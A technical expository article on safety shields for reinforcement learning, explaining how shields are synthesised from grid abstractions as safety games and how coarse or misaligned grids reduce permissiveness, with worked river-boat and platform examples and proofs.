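# How the coarseness of an abstract model limits what a safety shield permits

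## What a shield is and how it is computed from a finite model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward along with the next state. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (one of them the starting state), a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The agent usually doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it has to experiment.

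Experimenting is a problem wherever some mistakes are unacceptable. Designers can penalize unsafe behavior and hope the agent learns to avoid it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tried penalties from 0 to 1,000 on five control problems, including following another car and running an industrial oil pump. Larger penalties made the agents safer but never guaranteed safety.

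A shield is a rule that gives, for each state, the set of actions the agent may take, so that no sequence of permitted actions violates safety in the model the shield is computed from. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning. One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. The tank is still safe at 94 liters, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters and fill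 it completely. A shield has to look ahead in this way, so it needs a model of what the environment can do.

The model has to be finite, and it is usually much simpler than the real system. When the model is coarse, a shield that guarantees safety must also block safe actions, and in bad cases it blocks every safe action.

### During training or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues distinguished two places for a shield in the loop between agent and environment. A "preemptive" shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A "post-posed" shield comes after the agent, checks the chosen action, and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both can operate while the agent is still learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 review by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, makes the same distinction under the names pre-shielding and post-shielding.

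Other researchers use "pre-shield" and "post-shield" to distinguish when a shield is active, which is the more useful sense when discussing learning. Brorholt and colleagues define a pre-shield as one that is active during training, so the agent practices only with safe actions. A post-shield is added only after training and corrects a policy learned without it. In software, a pre-shield can be as simple as a Boolean mask with one yes-or-no entry per action. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies such a mask at every training step.

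Whether the shield is applied during training or only afterwards can affect performance a good deal. In the car-following problem, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average cost of 6,912 for agents that trained under the shield, compared with 11,371 for agents that received it after training, when the shield picked at random among the safe replacements. A policy that has learned to rely on unsafe moves performs worse when the shield keeps overriding them.

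A shield that corrects the agent's choices and one that lists them in advance can use the same set of allowed actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how to convert between the two in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The list contains exactly the choices that the correcting shield would leave unchanged. The agent's freedom therefore depends on how the set was computed, whichever kind of shield uses it.

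### From a continuous system to a grid

For a small finite environment, the model can be close to the environment itself. Koenighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a map of squares, where wind may push the drone off course. They leave out details that do not affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. They then replace the probabilities with an opponent. If the drone flies north from square 3A, it may land in 3B or be blown to 4B, and the opponent decides which. The model therefore treats a rare gust the same as a common one. This is pessimistic, but it yields an absolute guarantee that does not depend on favorable wind.

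Most physical systems have continuous states. Brorholt and colleagues use a bouncing ball as their running example, and its state is a pair of real numbers, height and velocity. Every tenth of a second a player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 meters up. The ball is "dead," and the system unsafe, once its height is at most 1 centimeter and its speed at most 1 meter per second. Because the system has infinitely many states, an algorithm that examines them one at a time would never finish. For systems with complicated dynamics, even reachability is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine in every case whether one state can reach another.

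The standard remedy is an abstraction, a finite model in which each abstract state stands for a set of real ones. The most common abstraction is a rectangular grid, which divides each axis into intervals of length γ, called the granularity. Each interval runs from kγ up to but not including (k+1)γ, for a whole number k. The resulting boxes are the cells, and every real state lies in exactly one of them. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a tool that automates the whole procedure, lets the user set a different side length for each dimension and shift the grid by an offset.

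All states in a cell get the same allowed actions. This makes the problem finite, but it can still be large. For the bouncing ball, a cell side length of 0.02 gives about 900,000 cells, and 0.01 gives 3.6 million. Halving the side length doubles the number of cells for each dimension, so a system with six variables would need 64 times as many.

### The computation, step by step

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the control problem on the grid as a two-player game. From the current cell, Player 1 chooses an action, and Player 2 chooses the next cell from those the action could lead to. Player 2 wins if the game reaches a cell that is not entirely safe, and Player 1 wins if the game goes on forever. This is a safety game, and solving it means finding every cell from which Player 1 can always win.

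To illustrate the computation, suppose a boat is on a river with a waterfall at the 4-kilometer mark. The state is the boat's distance downstream, and every position before the falls is safe. In each time step the boat can either drift 1 kilometer downstream or row. Rowing holds it in place before the 2-kilometer mark. From there on the current is too strong, and the boat slips half a kilometer downstream even while rowing. The grid has cells 1 kilometer long.

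The computation first marks the cells that lie entirely inside the safe set. In this example, they are the four cells above the falls, from [0, 1) to [3, 4). A cell that extended even slightly past the falls would not be marked.

The model has a transition from cell C to cell D under an action if that action can lead from at least one state in C to at least one state in D. Rowing from [3, 4) takes the boat to somewhere between 3.5 and 4.5 kilometers, so the model has one transition back to [3, 4) and another to [4, 5), past the falls. The model includes both transitions wherever the boat is within [3, 4).

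In each round, a marked cell loses its mark if it has no action whose successors were all marked when the round began. In the first round this happens to [3, 4), because both drifting and rowing may take the boat over the edge. The cell [2, 3) keeps its mark in that round because drifting leads to [3, 4), which was marked at the start. It loses its mark in the second round, because drifting leads to [3, 4), now unmarked, and rowing may lead there too. The third round changes nothing, because the boat can row from [1, 2) and stay where it is, and from [0, 1) both actions lead only to marked cells.

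The last step is to find the allowed actions in each remaining cell, which are those whose successor cells all remain. In [0, 1) the boat may drift or row, and in [1, 2) it may only row.

In symbols, let G be the grid, Act the set of actions and φ the set of safe states. Write G_φ for the cells that lie wholly inside φ, and C –a→ D for a transition from C to D under action a. The safe region R is the largest set of cells that satisfies

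R = G_φ ∩ { C ∈ G : ∃a ∈ Act ∀D ∈ G (C –a→ D ⇒ D ∈ R) }.

In words, a cell belongs to R if it lies wholly inside the safe set and (the sign ∩) there is some action (∃a) such that every cell D (∀D) to which that action may lead is also in R. The definition is circular because R appears on both sides of the equation, and a set that satisfies such an equation is called a fixed point. R has to be the largest such set because, if every action leads somewhere, the empty set also satisfies the equation but would give a shield that allows nothing. Starting from all of G_φ and removing only the cells that must be removed gives the largest solution. Each round before the last removes at least one cell, so the procedure must stop on a finite grid. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a suitable implementation runs in time proportional to the size of the game graph.

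For a cell C in the safe region, the shield then allows the actions

σ(C) = { a ∈ Act : ∀D ∈ G (C –a→ D ⇒ D ∈ R) }.

This is the same condition as before, but it now collects every action that meets it instead of asking whether there is one.

### Why safety carries over to the real system

The agent acts in the real system, so it needs a strategy over states, whereas the strategy σ computed from the grid is defined over cells. To apply σ, the agent looks up the cell that contains its current state and restricts itself to the actions σ gives for that cell. Brorholt and colleagues state a theorem in their 2023 paper that if σ is safe over cells, the resulting strategy is safe over states for runs that begin in the safe region. Shields and models whose guarantee carries over in this way are called sound.

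Suppose the system is in a state s whose cell C is in the safe region, and the agent takes an allowed action that leads to a state s′ in cell D. Since a state in C has reached a state in D, the model has a transition from C to D under that action. The shield allows an action only if all its transitions from C lead to cells in the safe region, so D is in the safe region. Therefore s′ is safe and the agent has at least one allowed action there, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

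For the safety argument to hold, the model only has to include everything the real system can do. A model that does this is called an over-approximation. It may also include behaviors that cannot occur, since extra transitions do not harm safety. The rule for drawing transitions produces an over-approximation automatically. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) bases its shields on a more general form of this condition, the feedback refinement relation, which requires the model to have a matching step for every step the real system can take under any disturbance. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015), which developed the notion, proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient if every controller for the model is to work on the real system through a simple lookup. Probabilistic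 versions also exist. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, a shield computed from a finite abstraction stays sound on the original model and always leaves the agent some action.

In practice, the list of transitions may be incomplete. Finding them all requires knowing where every state in a cell can go, and for many systems nobody can compute that exactly. Brorholt and colleagues simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and record the cells where the simulations end. This can miss a transition, and then the theorem no longer applies. With two points per dimension and a granularity of 0.02, the ball's shield allowed an unsafe run, but with four or more points, a million test episodes found none. The reachability tool JuliaReach offers a rigorous alternative by over-approximating the successors,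 but at a granularity of 0.01 it took 41 hours, while sampling with four points took 19 minutes. Many grid-based shields, including those from UPPAAL COSHY, therefore have strong statistical evidence of safety but no proof.

### Most permissive for the model, not for the system

Papers on shielding often call the result of this computation the "most permissive" or "maximally permissive" shield, or say that it interferes as little as possible. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a winning strategy as maximally permissive if it allows every run that any other winning strategy allows. Such a strategy disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Comparing strategies by the behaviors they allow goes back at least to *Permissive strategies*, a study of infinite games by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz.

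The claim is true of the game, but a different grid for the same river can produce a different shield. In the boat example, the 1-kilometer grid loses nothing because one of its boundaries happens to fall exactly where the current becomes too strong. With cells 2 kilometers long, the same procedure leaves only the cell [0, 2) and allows only rowing there. A boat at half a kilometer could safely drift once and then row, but the shield forbids drifting because a boat at 1.5 kilometers, in the same cell, could not do so safely. With cells 3 kilometers long, no cell survives, and the shield is empty, which means it allows no action anywhere. Each of the three shields is the most permissive one for its grid.

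Brorholt and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 paper with a system that needs no control. Its state circles an obstacle without ever touching it, so every starting point outside the obstacle is safe. On a grid with cells of side 1, the removals continue until no cells are left. The converse of the soundness theorem is therefore false, because a safe strategy over states may exist where none exists over cells.

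Corsi and colleagues call their controllers maximally permissive only "with respect to the abstraction". They warn that their method may fail to find a controller when one exists, or may find one that covers too few states. They consider some loss unavoidable for any sound method, because the general control problem for nonlinear systems is undecidable. A finer grid would help but require more computation.

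Choices that have little to do with the physics also affect what the shield permits. For example, a fast-falling ball can leave the range of velocities that the grid covers, and the user of UPPAAL COSHY must decide whether that counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield also forbids hitting a ball that is already moving too fast.

Heck and colleagues confirm that a classical shield, which tolerates no risk, makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy alone if the model is perfect. They also prove that this can fail once some risk is acceptable, even with a perfect model. In their counterexample, the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states, each state offers an action that leads to disaster, and the permitted risk is one half. A policy is therefore safe if it takes that action in only one of the states, but not if it does so in both. A shield's decisions depend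 only on the current state, so it cannot allow both of the safe policies without also allowing the unsafe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have "minimum interference" among those that enforce the safety rule on all MDPs that fit the given abstraction. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an MDP in which every move the abstraction permits has some positive probability. Taking the action in that MDP creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove, so the shield is right to block it there, but the agent may be learning in a different MDP.

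In the water tank example, the abstraction specifies only that the outflow is between 0 and 1 liter per second. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which could drain 3 liters, so with 3 liters in the tank the shield must keep the valve open. A tank whose outflow never exceeds half a liter per second fits the same abstraction and gets the same shield, even though closing its valve at 3 liters would leave at least 1.5 liters when the valve could open again.

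## How permissiveness is defined and measured

Measuring how much a coarse model reduces permissiveness requires a way to compare shields. In the most basic comparison, which uses no numbers, one shield is at least as permissive as another if it allows every policy the other allows. Heck and colleagues order shields this way, and say that a shield allows a policy if it never changes any of that policy's choices.

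Bernet and colleagues compared strategies by the runs each permits, counting only runs that start in states where that strategy is sure to win. This restriction matters for shields because two shields can have different safe regions, and one includes the other only if the comparison holds from every starting state. If both shields depend only on the current state, one is at least as permissive as the other if it allows, in every state, all the actions the other allows.

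For absolute safety on a fixed finite model, one strategy is the most permissive under this ordering. Bernet and colleagues prove that every safety game has a winning strategy that allows everything the other winning strategies allow, and that it needs no memory of the past.

Other kinds of goal usually have no largest winning strategy. In one example from Bernet and colleagues, the player may pass through a certain state only finitely often. One winning strategy allows fewer than five visits, another fewer than six, and so on. A strategy that included all of these would also allow endless visits, so it would not win. They prove that a game has a largest winning strategy only if it is essentially a safety game.

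Even when a largest shield exists, designers may not compute it. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) built shields for rules about numbers as well as yes-or-no facts. One design follows a single precomputed controller, and the other permits any output after which the rules can still be satisfied. They prove that the second never corrects a run that the first has made safe, so the second is less intrusive. But it is slower to compute, and they note that designers usually settle for a less permissive shield for efficiency.

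### Why many shields are incomparable

Shields from different grids often cannot be ranked by inclusion. In the boat example, the truly safe choices are to row anywhere before the 2-kilometer mark and to drift anywhere before the 1-kilometer mark. The grid with 1-kilometer cells permits exactly these choices.

Now suppose the cells are 600 meters long. The cell from 1.8 to 2.4 kilometers reaches into the strong current, so the shield excludes the whole cell, including the safe stretch before 2 kilometers. The shield allows drifting only in the first cell, because a boat that drifts from the second could end up past 1.8 kilometers. The table compares this shield with those from the 1-kilometer and 2-kilometer grids.

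| Cell length | Where the boat may row | Where it may drift | Length of safe region | Share of safe choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 to 2 km | 0 to 1 km | 2 km | 100% |
| 600 m | 0 to 1.8 km | 0 to 0.6 km | 1.8 km | 80% |
| 2 km | 0 to 2 km | nowhere | 2 km | 67% |

The 1-kilometer shield includes both the 600-meter and the 2-kilometer shields. Neither of these two includes the other, because of these two, only the 600-meter shield allows a boat at half a kilometer to drift once and then row, and only the 2-kilometer shield allows a boat at 1.9 kilometers to take any action.

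### Numerical measures and what they miss

Any two shields can be ranked by a numerical measure of permissiveness, but the ranking depends on which measure is used. For example, the last two columns of the table rank the 600-meter and 2-kilometer shields in opposite orders.

The last column gives the share of safe state-action pairs that the shield allows. Rowing is safe along 2 kilometers of river and drifting along 1, which makes 3 in total. The 600-meter shield allows 1.8 plus 0.6, or 2.4 of the 3, while the 2-kilometer shield allows 2. This measure comes closest to the definition of permissiveness, but it requires knowing which pairs are safe, and for most continuous systems nobody knows that exactly. It also gives every pair the same weight, including pairs in states the agent never visits and pairs whose action offers the only route to the goal.

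Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, let the designer set a penalty for blocking each action in each state, based on the action's importance. A "static" score adds up the penalties over all states. A "dynamic" score adds them up along a run and takes the worst expected total over all the strategies the controller permits, so states that no run reaches add nothing. Dräger and colleagues caution that the scores are meant for ranking controllers and may have no meaning on their own. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, had earlier measured permissiveness by the average number or weight of the moves a strategy blocks.

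The volume of the safe region, which for the boat is a length, is easier to obtain because it needs only the shield itself. It shows where the agent can operate but not how much choice the agent has there. By this measure the 2-kilometer shield scores the same as the perfect one, although it allows the boat only one action.

A simpler check is whether the initial state lies in the safe region. If it does not, the shield allows no action at the start and the safety guarantee never takes effect. This check rules out the 600-meter shield for a boat that starts at 1.9 kilometers. All three shields pass for a boat that starts at half a kilometer, but passing does not mean the boat can get anywhere from there.

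The remaining measures involve an agent. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the intervention rate as

IR = E[ 1( π(x) ∉ c(x) ) ],

where π(x) is the action the agent proposes in state x, c(x) is the set of actions the shield allows there, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The average E is over the states that the agent visits while the shield is correcting it. The shield thus influences which states count, and a more permissive shield can end up intervening more.

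A shield that permits more can still intervene more often. Suppose a boat starts at half a kilometer, and its agent tries to drift on one step in ten before the 1-kilometer mark and on every step beyond it. The 2-kilometer shield makes the boat row whenever the agent tries to drift, so the boat stays where it is and the intervention rate is 10%. The 1-kilometer shield allows everything the 2-kilometer shield does, and also lets the boat drift from its starting position. After about ten steps the boat is at 1.5 kilometers, where the shield must override every further attempt to drift, so the intervention rate climbs toward 100%.

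Stolz and colleagues saw a similar divergence in simulations of a vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. The shield intervened more often when they weakened the brakes, because it had to assume longer stopping distances. It also intervened more often when they made the vehicle lighter, even though a lighter vehicle needs less distance to stop. With the lighter vehicle, the agent earned a similar or higher reward and reached the goal about as often or more often.

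The return, or total reward, of an agent trained under a shield shows most directly how much the shield reduces performance in practice, but it also depends on the reward function and the learning algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compared several ways of training agents under a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In one set of runs, the plain methods led to 170 interventions on average and a return of −177. Adding a penalty to training cut the interventions to 0.48 and raised the return to −24.6, while another method had 7.84 interventions and a return of −7.5. The returns under the penalty had a standard deviation of 41, so the difference between the last two is uncertain. Both returns were much higher than that of the plain methods because the agents were trained differently, but someone who looked only at returns could mistake this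 for a difference between shields.

### When some risk is acceptable

All of this assumes that there is a best shield to compare others against. One exists for absolute safety, but may not exist if the designer accepts some risk. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of reaching a bad state, there is a model on which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

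Their counterexample needs only five states. Two of them, left and right, are equally likely, and the permitted risk is one half. The agent may take the risky action in either of these two states but not in both.

A shield that uses the whole history does no better here than one that uses only the current state, because a run visits only one side and does not show what the agent would have done on the other. For limits other than one half, the proof adjusts the model's probabilities so that the overall risk is acceptable exactly when the risk in this part is at most one half.

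Since no shield can have both properties here, Heck and colleagues define weaker ones. Their "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It never changes a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the actions it permits on any one path are consistent with some safe policy. In the five-state model, a risky action on the left adds a risk of one half, which is within the limit, so the shield permits it. It permits the risky action on the right for the same reason, which brings the total risk to 1.

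The "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It is safe, and it intervenes only when the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. In the five-state model, it still blocks both risky actions.

The "saturated" shields fall between these two. A saturated shield is safe, and no safe shield allows everything it allows and more. One saturated shield permits the risky action on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. Neither allows everything the other does, and Heck and colleagues prove that this holds for any two saturated shields, unless they differ only in how they treat policies they don't allow.

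### How much an exact model can still block

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they start from the classical shield and approach a saturated one by going through choices the agent has made, permitting each one if the shield remains safe with it added. The offline version learns from recorded behavior, and the online version updates between episodes.

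They tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, with three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one that preferred safe choices, and one that acted at random. They measured permissiveness as the expected share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed over the first 50 steps. The table gives this share for the greedy agent at a permitted risk of 20%.

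| Model | States | Classical | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 797 | 77.1% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Drone, small map | 1,859 | 20.7% | 53.8% | 65.6% |
| Drone, large map | about 87,000 | 16.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

In the corridor, the classical shield blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices, even though the agent's risk without any shield was 12.5%, already within the limit. The offline shield did not always allow more choices than the classical one. For the random agent on the small drone map, both allowed 72.2%.

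This measure depends on the agent in the same way as the intervention rate. On the large drone map, the same classical shield scored 16.0% with the greedy agent, 76.2% with the random agent and 98.7% with the timid one. Small differences can also be misleading. The pessimistic shield allows everything the classical shield allows, but with the random agent on the power-management problem it scored 79.4%, below the classical shield's 79.8%, most likely because the first figure came from simulation and the second from exact computation.

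Every shield in these experiments used the full MDP, with no grid and no merged states. The corridor shield blocked 98% of choices because it allowed no risk where a 20% risk was acceptable, not because its model was coarse.

The permissiveness lost to coarseness is the difference between what the coarse shield permits and what the best shield for the exact system permits under the same safety requirement. Comparing the coarse shield with an unshielded agent would overstate the loss. In the boat example, 4 kilometers of river before the falls and two actions give 8 kilometers' worth of choices. The 2-kilometer shield blocks 6 kilometers' worth, but a perfect shield would block 5 of those 6 as well. The coarse grid is responsible only for blocking the remaining kilometer, which is drifting before the 1-kilometer mark.

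Where some risk is acceptable, there may be no single best shield to compare with. In the five-state model, a shield that blocks the risky action on the right loses some permissiveness compared with one saturated shield but none compared with another. Neither result is due to a coarse model.

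## Why a coarse grid removes safe actions: mathematical analysis

Suppose a robot stands on a platform 4 meters long, so that its position x lies in [0, 4). At each step it moves exactly 1 meter left or right, and stepping off either end is unsafe. Moving right is safe when x < 3, and moving left is safe when x ≥ 1. Every position has at least one safe move, so the robot can stay on the platform forever wherever it starts. Each action is safe on 3 of the platform's 4 meters, so 75% of all state-action pairs are safe. A perfect shield allows all of these, and no sound shield can allow more.

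### Three ways to lose a safe action

If the platform is divided into cells 1.5 meters long, the resulting shield allows the robot to move right in [0, 1.5) and left in [1.5, 3), and nothing else. These position-action pairs cover a total length of 3 meters, half the total for all safe pairs. The shield excludes the other half for three reasons.

The shield allows the same actions at every position in a cell. Moving left is safe at 1.2 meters, but the position 0.5 meters is in the same cell, and a step left from there ends off the platform. The shield therefore blocks moving left throughout [0, 1.5), including the half meter from 1 to 1.5 where it is safe.

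The coarse grid removes another meter at the edge of the safe set. The cell [3, 4.5) extends past the end of the platform, so the computation discards the whole cell before the first round. A robot at 3.5 meters could safely step left, but the shield permits no action there.

The remaining 1.5 meters result from discarding that cell. Moving right is safe from everywhere in [1.5, 3) and takes the robot to somewhere in [2.5, 4). Part of that range lies in the discarded cell, so the shield blocks the move. This loss can spread, because a cell is also discarded if its last remaining action may lead to a discarded cell, and the cells that lead to it may then lose actions too.

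The loss spreads because the model doesn't record where in a cell the robot is. A robot at 1.6 meters that steps right lands at 2.6, well short of the discarded cell. The model still has a transition from the robot's cell into the discarded one, because a robot at 2.5 would land there. For the robot at 1.6, this is a spurious transition, one that the model allows but the real system cannot make from that state. In the two-player game, the opponent can in effect move the robot anywhere in its cell before every step, so the error can build up over many steps. Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, say spurious transitions are why abstraction-based methods are prone to finding no safe cells at all.

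Brorholt and colleagues encountered this build-up in their 2024 paper when they tried to balance a pole on a moving cart. With a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the full computation discarded every cell. When they stopped it after three rounds, the remaining cells had roughly the right outline. A strategy based on those cells is guaranteed to be safe for only three steps, so they used the outline only as a guide for designing a better grid.

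### The same platform with other cells

The table shows what the shield allows for several grids. Unless it says otherwise, the grid has a cell edge at 0.

| Cell width | Robot may move right | Robot may move left | Share of all pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect shield | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 75% |
| 4 | nowhere | nowhere | 0% |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 37.5% |
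| 1 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 75% |
| 1, shifted by 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 to 2.4 | 1.6 to 4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 4 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 75% |

With a width of 4, the whole platform is one cell. A step left is unsafe from some positions in it, and a step right is unsafe from others, so the shield is empty. On a grid that starts at 0, every width above 2 gives an empty shield, because only one cell fits on the platform and either action can lead out of that cell.

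With a width of 2, the safe region is the entire platform, but the shield allows the robot to move only right from [0, 2) and only left from [2, 4). Wherever it starts, the robot soon alternates between [1, 2) and [2, 3). Suppose its task is to reach a goal at [3, 4). It can enter the goal only by moving right from [2, 3), which the shield blocks. A robot that starts outside the goal can therefore never reach it, however long it trains, even though the true system has a safe route of at most three steps.

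As on the river, a finer grid can be more restrictive. Cells 0.8 meters wide allow 60% of the pairs, while 1-meter cells allow 75%. Similarly, 1.5-meter cells allow fewer pairs than 2-meter cells do. With 0.8-meter cells, whether the robot can reach the goal depends on its exact starting point. From 0.3 it can step to 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3, but from 0.5 it only gets as far as 2.5, where the shield blocks the last step.

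The position of the grid's cells matters as well as their width. Shifting the 1-meter grid by half a meter leaves a cell hanging over each end of the platform, and the share falls from 75% to 50%. Now suppose the cells are 0.9 meters wide, with edges at 0.65, 1.55, 2.45 and 3.35, so that three whole cells fit on the platform. From the middle cell, a step left may end as low as 0.55 and a step right may end almost as high as 3.45. Both ranges reach into the discarded cells at the ends, so the computation removes the middle cell in the first round. The other two cells each have one action left, but that action may lead to the middle cell, so the second round removes them too and the shield is empty. The 2-meter grid kept the whole platform, although its cells are more than twice as wide.

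### Splitting cells never removes an allowed action

Refinement reliably helps if the designer splits existing cells without moving their edges. Let G be a grid with safe region R and shield σ, and let G′ be a grid made by cutting cells of G into pieces, with safe region R′ and shield σ′. The claim is that if a cell C is in R, then every piece C′ of C is in R′, and σ′(C′) includes every action in σ(C).

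To prove this, let Q be the set of all pieces of cells in R. Each cell in R lies entirely inside the safe set, so its pieces do too. The computation on G′ therefore begins with all of Q marked.

Let C′ be a piece of a cell C in R, and let a be any action that σ allows in C. If the finer model has a transition from C′ to some cell D′ under a, then a state in C′ can reach a state in D′ under a. The first state also lies in C, and the second lies in the coarse cell D that contains D′, so the coarse model has a transition from C to D under a. Since σ allows a in C, D must be in R. D′ is a piece of D, so it is in Q.

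Every piece in Q thus has an action that leads only to pieces in Q. A cell loses its mark only when each of its actions has an unmarked successor, so no piece in Q can be the first to lose its mark. Every piece in Q therefore stays marked, so Q is contained in R′. Because a leads from C′ only to cells in Q, the finer shield allows a in C′.

This result does not apply to the 0.8-meter grid, because that grid does not come from splitting 1-meter cells. Its cell [0.8, 1.6) covers parts of two 1-meter cells and contains the boundary between them, where moving left becomes safe. The shield therefore has to block moving left throughout the cell. Splitting the 0.8-meter cells in half raises the share from 60% to 70%, and halving them again raises it to 75%, consistent with the theorem that splitting cells cannot lower the share. The resulting grid needs 20 cells to permit the same share as the four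 well-placed cells of the 1-meter grid.

The proof assumes that when a cell is split, its pieces have no transitions that the original cell lacked. This holds when the transitions are exact, but it can fail when designers estimate them by simulating from sample points, because a smaller cell's samples may include a point that the larger cell's samples missed. Splitting can then reveal a dangerous transition and remove an action, which corrects the coarser shield, since it was unsound to allow that action.

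### How small the cells must be

A designer wants to know in advance that a grid is fine enough to avoid an empty shield. The system's margin for error gives a sufficient condition.

Let K be a set of safe states. Suppose that from every state in K there is some action that always lands at least a distance e inside K, so that every point within e of the landing point also belongs to K. Suppose also that the dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L: two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after the same action. Then the shield is not empty on any grid whose cells have a diameter of at most

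d = e / (L + 1).

To see why, suppose a cell C lies wholly inside K and an action a takes some state x in C to a point at least e inside K. Any other state y in C is within d of x, so a takes it to a point within Ld of where x lands. Every point of the cell where y lands is within d of y's landing point, and therefore within Ld + d = (L + 1)d of x's. Since (L + 1)d is at most e, that whole cell lies inside K.

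The action a therefore leads from C only to cells that lie wholly inside K. Each of those cells also has such an action, so none can be the first to lose its mark, and they all stay marked. At least one such cell exists, because the cell containing any landing point is no wider than e and so lies inside K.

On the platform, let K be all of [0, 4). From the left half the robot can step right, and from the right half it can step left. Either step lands it in [1, 3), at least 1 meter from both ends, so e = 1. Each action shifts all positions by the same amount, so distances between positions do not change and L = 1. The condition guarantees a non-empty shield for cells up to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 meters wide.

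The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the grid starts at 0, the shield is non-empty for every width up to 2, four times the limit the condition guarantees. Much of the gap arises because the condition has to cover every placement of the grid. For equal cells placed anywhere, the true limit on this platform is 0.8, because for every width between 0.8 and 1 some placement empties the shield, as in the 0.9-meter example.

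When the grid lines up with the edge of K, the condition relaxes to e/L. No cell then straddles the edge, so any cell the robot lands in is inside K, and the argument no longer needs the extra d. Li and Liu prove a result of this form for systems that switch among finitely many modes. Their algorithm bisects the given safe set into boxes, so the boxes fit that set from the start. If the smallest boxes are no wider than the margin divided by L, the algorithm finds a safe region that contains every set with that margin. If that region is empty, no set with that margin exists.

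The guaranteed width can be very small. Li and Liu give an example of a two-variable linear system that must stay in a square with sides of 2. They estimate a margin of 0.0031 and a stretching factor of 1.196, which allows boxes about 0.0026 wide. A uniform grid of that width would need almost 600,000 cells. Li and Liu used a width of 0.001 and note that larger boxes would work in practice, because the margin is a cautious estimate. For most nonlinear systems nobody knows the margin beforehand, so they suggest starting with large boxes and shrinking them until the result is no longer empty, which also gives a numerical estimate of the margin.

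The same factor L + 1 appears in a more general theorem by Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*. Besides safety, it covers tasks such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. Let δ₂ be a disturbance at each step that some controller could withstand, and δ₁ a smaller disturbance that the computed controller should withstand. The grid is fine enough if

δ₁ + L(η + μ) + η + ε ≤ δ₂,

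where η is the cell width, μ is the spacing between the actions the model considers, and ε is the error in computing successors. The safe set also has to shrink slightly, to leave room for the cells at its edge. With finitely many actions, exact successors and δ₁ = 0, the inequality reduces to η ≤ δ₂/(L + 1). A coarse grid thus costs about as much as an extra disturbance, and the shield survives if the system could have withstood that disturbance anyway.

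Some systems with zero margin still get a usable shield. In the river example, rowing at best holds the boat in place, so a boat at the downstream edge of any set K can never get deeper into K, and the margin is zero. The 1-kilometer grid works because rowing maps each cell before the 2-kilometer mark exactly onto itself, so the opponent gains nothing from moving the boat within its cell.

### An orbit that no rectangular grid can follow

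The boat's motion happens to line up with the grid, but circular motion does not, which is why the shield was empty for Brorholt and colleagues' system that circles an obstacle. That system is a harmonic oscillator whose state (x, y) moves around the origin at constant speed. Both coordinates range from −2 to 2, and the only action has no effect. The state turns through about 69 degrees in each control period of 1.2 time units.

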